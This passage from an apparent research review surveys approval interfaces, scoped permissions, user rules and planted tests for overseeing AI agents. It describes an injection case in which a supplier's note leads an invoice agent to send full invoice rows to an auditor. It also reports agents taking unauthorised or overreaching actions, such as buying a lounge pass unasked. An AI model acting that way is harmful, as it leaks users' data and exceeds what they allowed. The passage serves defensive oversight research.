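An accurate prompt can also leave out what the user needs to know. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Harm can also build up over several steps that each look acceptable. For example, a user might ask an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". An injection in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the user could detect the problem only from the file's history.

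Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four interfaces on requests like this. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 per interface, each made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were unsafe. The study measured how people approve actions, not how they read raw content.

The ordinary prompt gave a short description of the action. The second interface added the exact details of the tool call, such as the file and recipient. The third also quoted the user's original instruction and listed everything the agent had done, in order. The fourth, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but connected them. Just above the buttons, it showed that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It highlighted the events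 that supported this statement but didn't indicate whether the action broke the user's instruction.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
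| Full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the additional benefit of organising it is uncertain. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the ledger's rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points below the log's, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log, though both were much more work than the ordinary prompt.

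People also refused more legitimate requests as the interfaces improved, so they might simply have become more suspicious. Signal detection theory can separate suspicion from the ability to tell the requests apart. That ability, called sensitivity (*d′*), rose from about 1.26 with the ordinary prompt to 1.60 with the log and 1.77 with the ledger, so people did get better at telling the requests apart. They also became more suspicious, as the threshold for refusing fell from 1.38 to 1.07.

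The ledger did not reduce approvals of requests whose danger depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain a file that has passed through several others.

In real use, unsafe requests would be far rarer than one in two. Suppose the rates and median times in the table held for 10,000 requests, ten of them unsafe. With the ordinary prompt, people would spend about 45 hours, stop four or five unsafe requests and wrongly refuse about 830 legitimate ones. With the ledger, they would spend about 92 hours, stop seven or eight and wrongly refuse about 1,420. Because of the prevalence effect, they would probably stop fewer unsafe requests than this in both cases.

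The volunteers also saw only correct statements about where each file came from. In a separate test, the monitoring software that produces these statements detected 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues worry that people may trust a wrong statement too readily, and recommend testing this.

The same software can block actions instead of informing a person. In tests with no human reviewer, two small models carried out unauthorised actions in 110 of 240 attack runs without the block and 13 of 240 with it. The number of harmless tasks they completed fell from 214 to 206 of 240 with the block. These results support using fixed rules, at least where the user has given an instruction as clear as "summary totals only".

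### Permissions with a limited scope

Many prompts let users allow an action once or always allow the tool. The second option saves time but can permit far more than the user meant. Someone who chooses it when an assistant asks to email a brochure to one customer may also have let the assistant email any file to anyone.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system that offers users narrower choices. For example, a user could allow the assistant to read files in one supplier's folder or send certain attachments to one address. A language model first classifies each tool call by what it reads, where the data goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call changes. Fixed rules then compare the call with what the user has already allowed. If the call goes beyond that, ConLeash asks the user again.

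Li and colleagues had 16 people use both ConLeash and an ordinary prompt. People chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of tool calls automatically because an earlier permission covered them. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

These figures measure convenience and preference, not how often people refused a harmful request. That matters because only three of the 16 said they read permission prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. A narrow permission limits the damage from such a click, but it doesn't make the person read the next request more carefully.

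Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real coding sessions. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond what the user had allowed. Claude Code's auto mode stopped six, but it is designed to stop dangerous actions, and most of these calls were not obviously dangerous. About one call in five (291 of 1,435) went beyond existing permissions and could still lead to a question. Neither test involved people reading untrusted text.

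### Rules that users write themselves

Users could avoid many questions by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional background in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the user's request.

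One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had referred to them. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Every action | Model review first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
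| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching requests approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules reduced the number of requests by about 40% but made people less safe. They did not reliably save time in the short session, though they might save more with longer use. The difference in safety was statistically reliable compared with the group that approved everything, but less certain compared with the model-review group.

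The immediate reason is that people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, people had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked the two unwanted actions and no useful ones, 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

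It is less clear why this group approved so much more often. The requests they saw depended on their own rules, so the groups aren't strictly comparable, but this can't explain the whole gap. Thirty-one of the 35 people received the request for the lounge pass, and 19 approved it. If the other four had all received it and refused, the approval rate would still have been 54%, compared with 32% in the group asked about every action. People who wrote rules may feel they have already dealt with the risk, though Yan's experiment didn't test this.

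This group received fewer requests than the first and judged them worse, which counts against the theory that people judge better when software asks them less. But 18 actions are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about a full working day. The assistant also added the extra actions without being prompted by an injection, and participants approved actions without reading any untrusted content.

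### Making people judge first

Another remedy requires people to think before they can accept a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of this on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. In one version, people made their own choice before seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds to see the AI's choice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

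Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion and explanation picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. People using the versions that forced them to think did so 27% of the time, and people with no AI 49%. Forcing people to think therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice, and it did not change average performance across all the questions. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from being forced to think.

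Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such measures failed to make participants less influenced by an AI's recommendations when judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This supports showing the two account numbers side by side, since comparing them takes seconds.

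The meal experiment involved no untrusted text, but a similar idea has worked well against phishing emails. In *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 2,673 people in the United States, Germany and Japan play an employee who handles a company mailbox. When they clicked a link, some participants had to identify the website's domain name by choosing it from a list, highlighting it or typing it. If the answer didn't match the real destination, the software warned them.

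These tasks cut the success rate of phishing emails from 74% to 35%. Showing the address again and asking for confirmation cut it only to 57%, so the benefit came from more than the interruption. The tasks worked best on addresses with a small misspelling, where the rate fell from 79% to 17%. They work less well when a fraudster adds a word to a company's name, because the reader has to know that the longer address isn't the company's.

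Each task took 7 to 10 seconds on average, so 10,000 links would take about 19 to 28 hours. Lain and colleagues report that the tasks added some annoyance and false alarms, and recommend using them only occasionally. The success rates come from a role-play and may differ in real work, but all the groups played the same role. This is the best evidence that changing the interface can help people who read untrusted content.

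The tasks work because the reader supplies information the software doesn't have, namely where they meant to go. The equivalent for the supplier's invoice would be making the user type the account number from an earlier invoice before paying. But if that number is already on file, the software can compare the two without the user's help.

### Changing warnings and planted tests

People habituate to a warning partly because it always looks the same, so a designer can vary its colour, layout or wording. Vance, Anderson and colleagues tested varied warnings in their experiments. Attention to these declined less over the working week than attention to ordinary warnings, and people continued to heed them more in the three-week phone experiment. The experiments covered warnings and permission requests, not reading untrusted text. Varying a prompt's appearance adds no items to review, but it can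 only make people look at the prompt. If the prompt omits the history of report.csv, someone who looks carefully still can't tell that the file is unsafe.

To counter the rarity of real threats, airport software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into some X-ray pictures of real luggage, and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. This makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback, as did the only remedy that worked for Wolfe and colleagues. An email assistant could test its users in the same way with fake invoices.

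To raise the share of suspicious items from 10 in 10,000 to one in 20, the software would have to add about 516 tests, which would take under nine hours at a minute each. The false alarms would take longer. Suppose the tests raised the hit rate of the reader in the earlier example from 30% back to 70%, and the false-alarm rate from 0.35% back to 5%. The reader would catch four more attacks but also raise about 465 more false alarms, and spend about 39 more hours on phone calls. Counting both the tests and the calls, each additional attack caught would take about 12 hours.

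In the closest trial on untrusted text, at UC San Diego Health, training after failed phishing tests barely helped. But its monthly tests were much rarer than one item in 20, and it compared kinds of feedback rather than numbers of tests.

Planted tests also measure how well reviewers are doing. A company that sees ten real frauds a year can't estimate its reviewers' hit rate from those, especially since it may never learn of the ones they missed. With 500 tests, it could estimate a hit rate of 70% to within about four percentage points. But the estimate applies to real attacks only if the test emails are as convincing as a real fraudster's.
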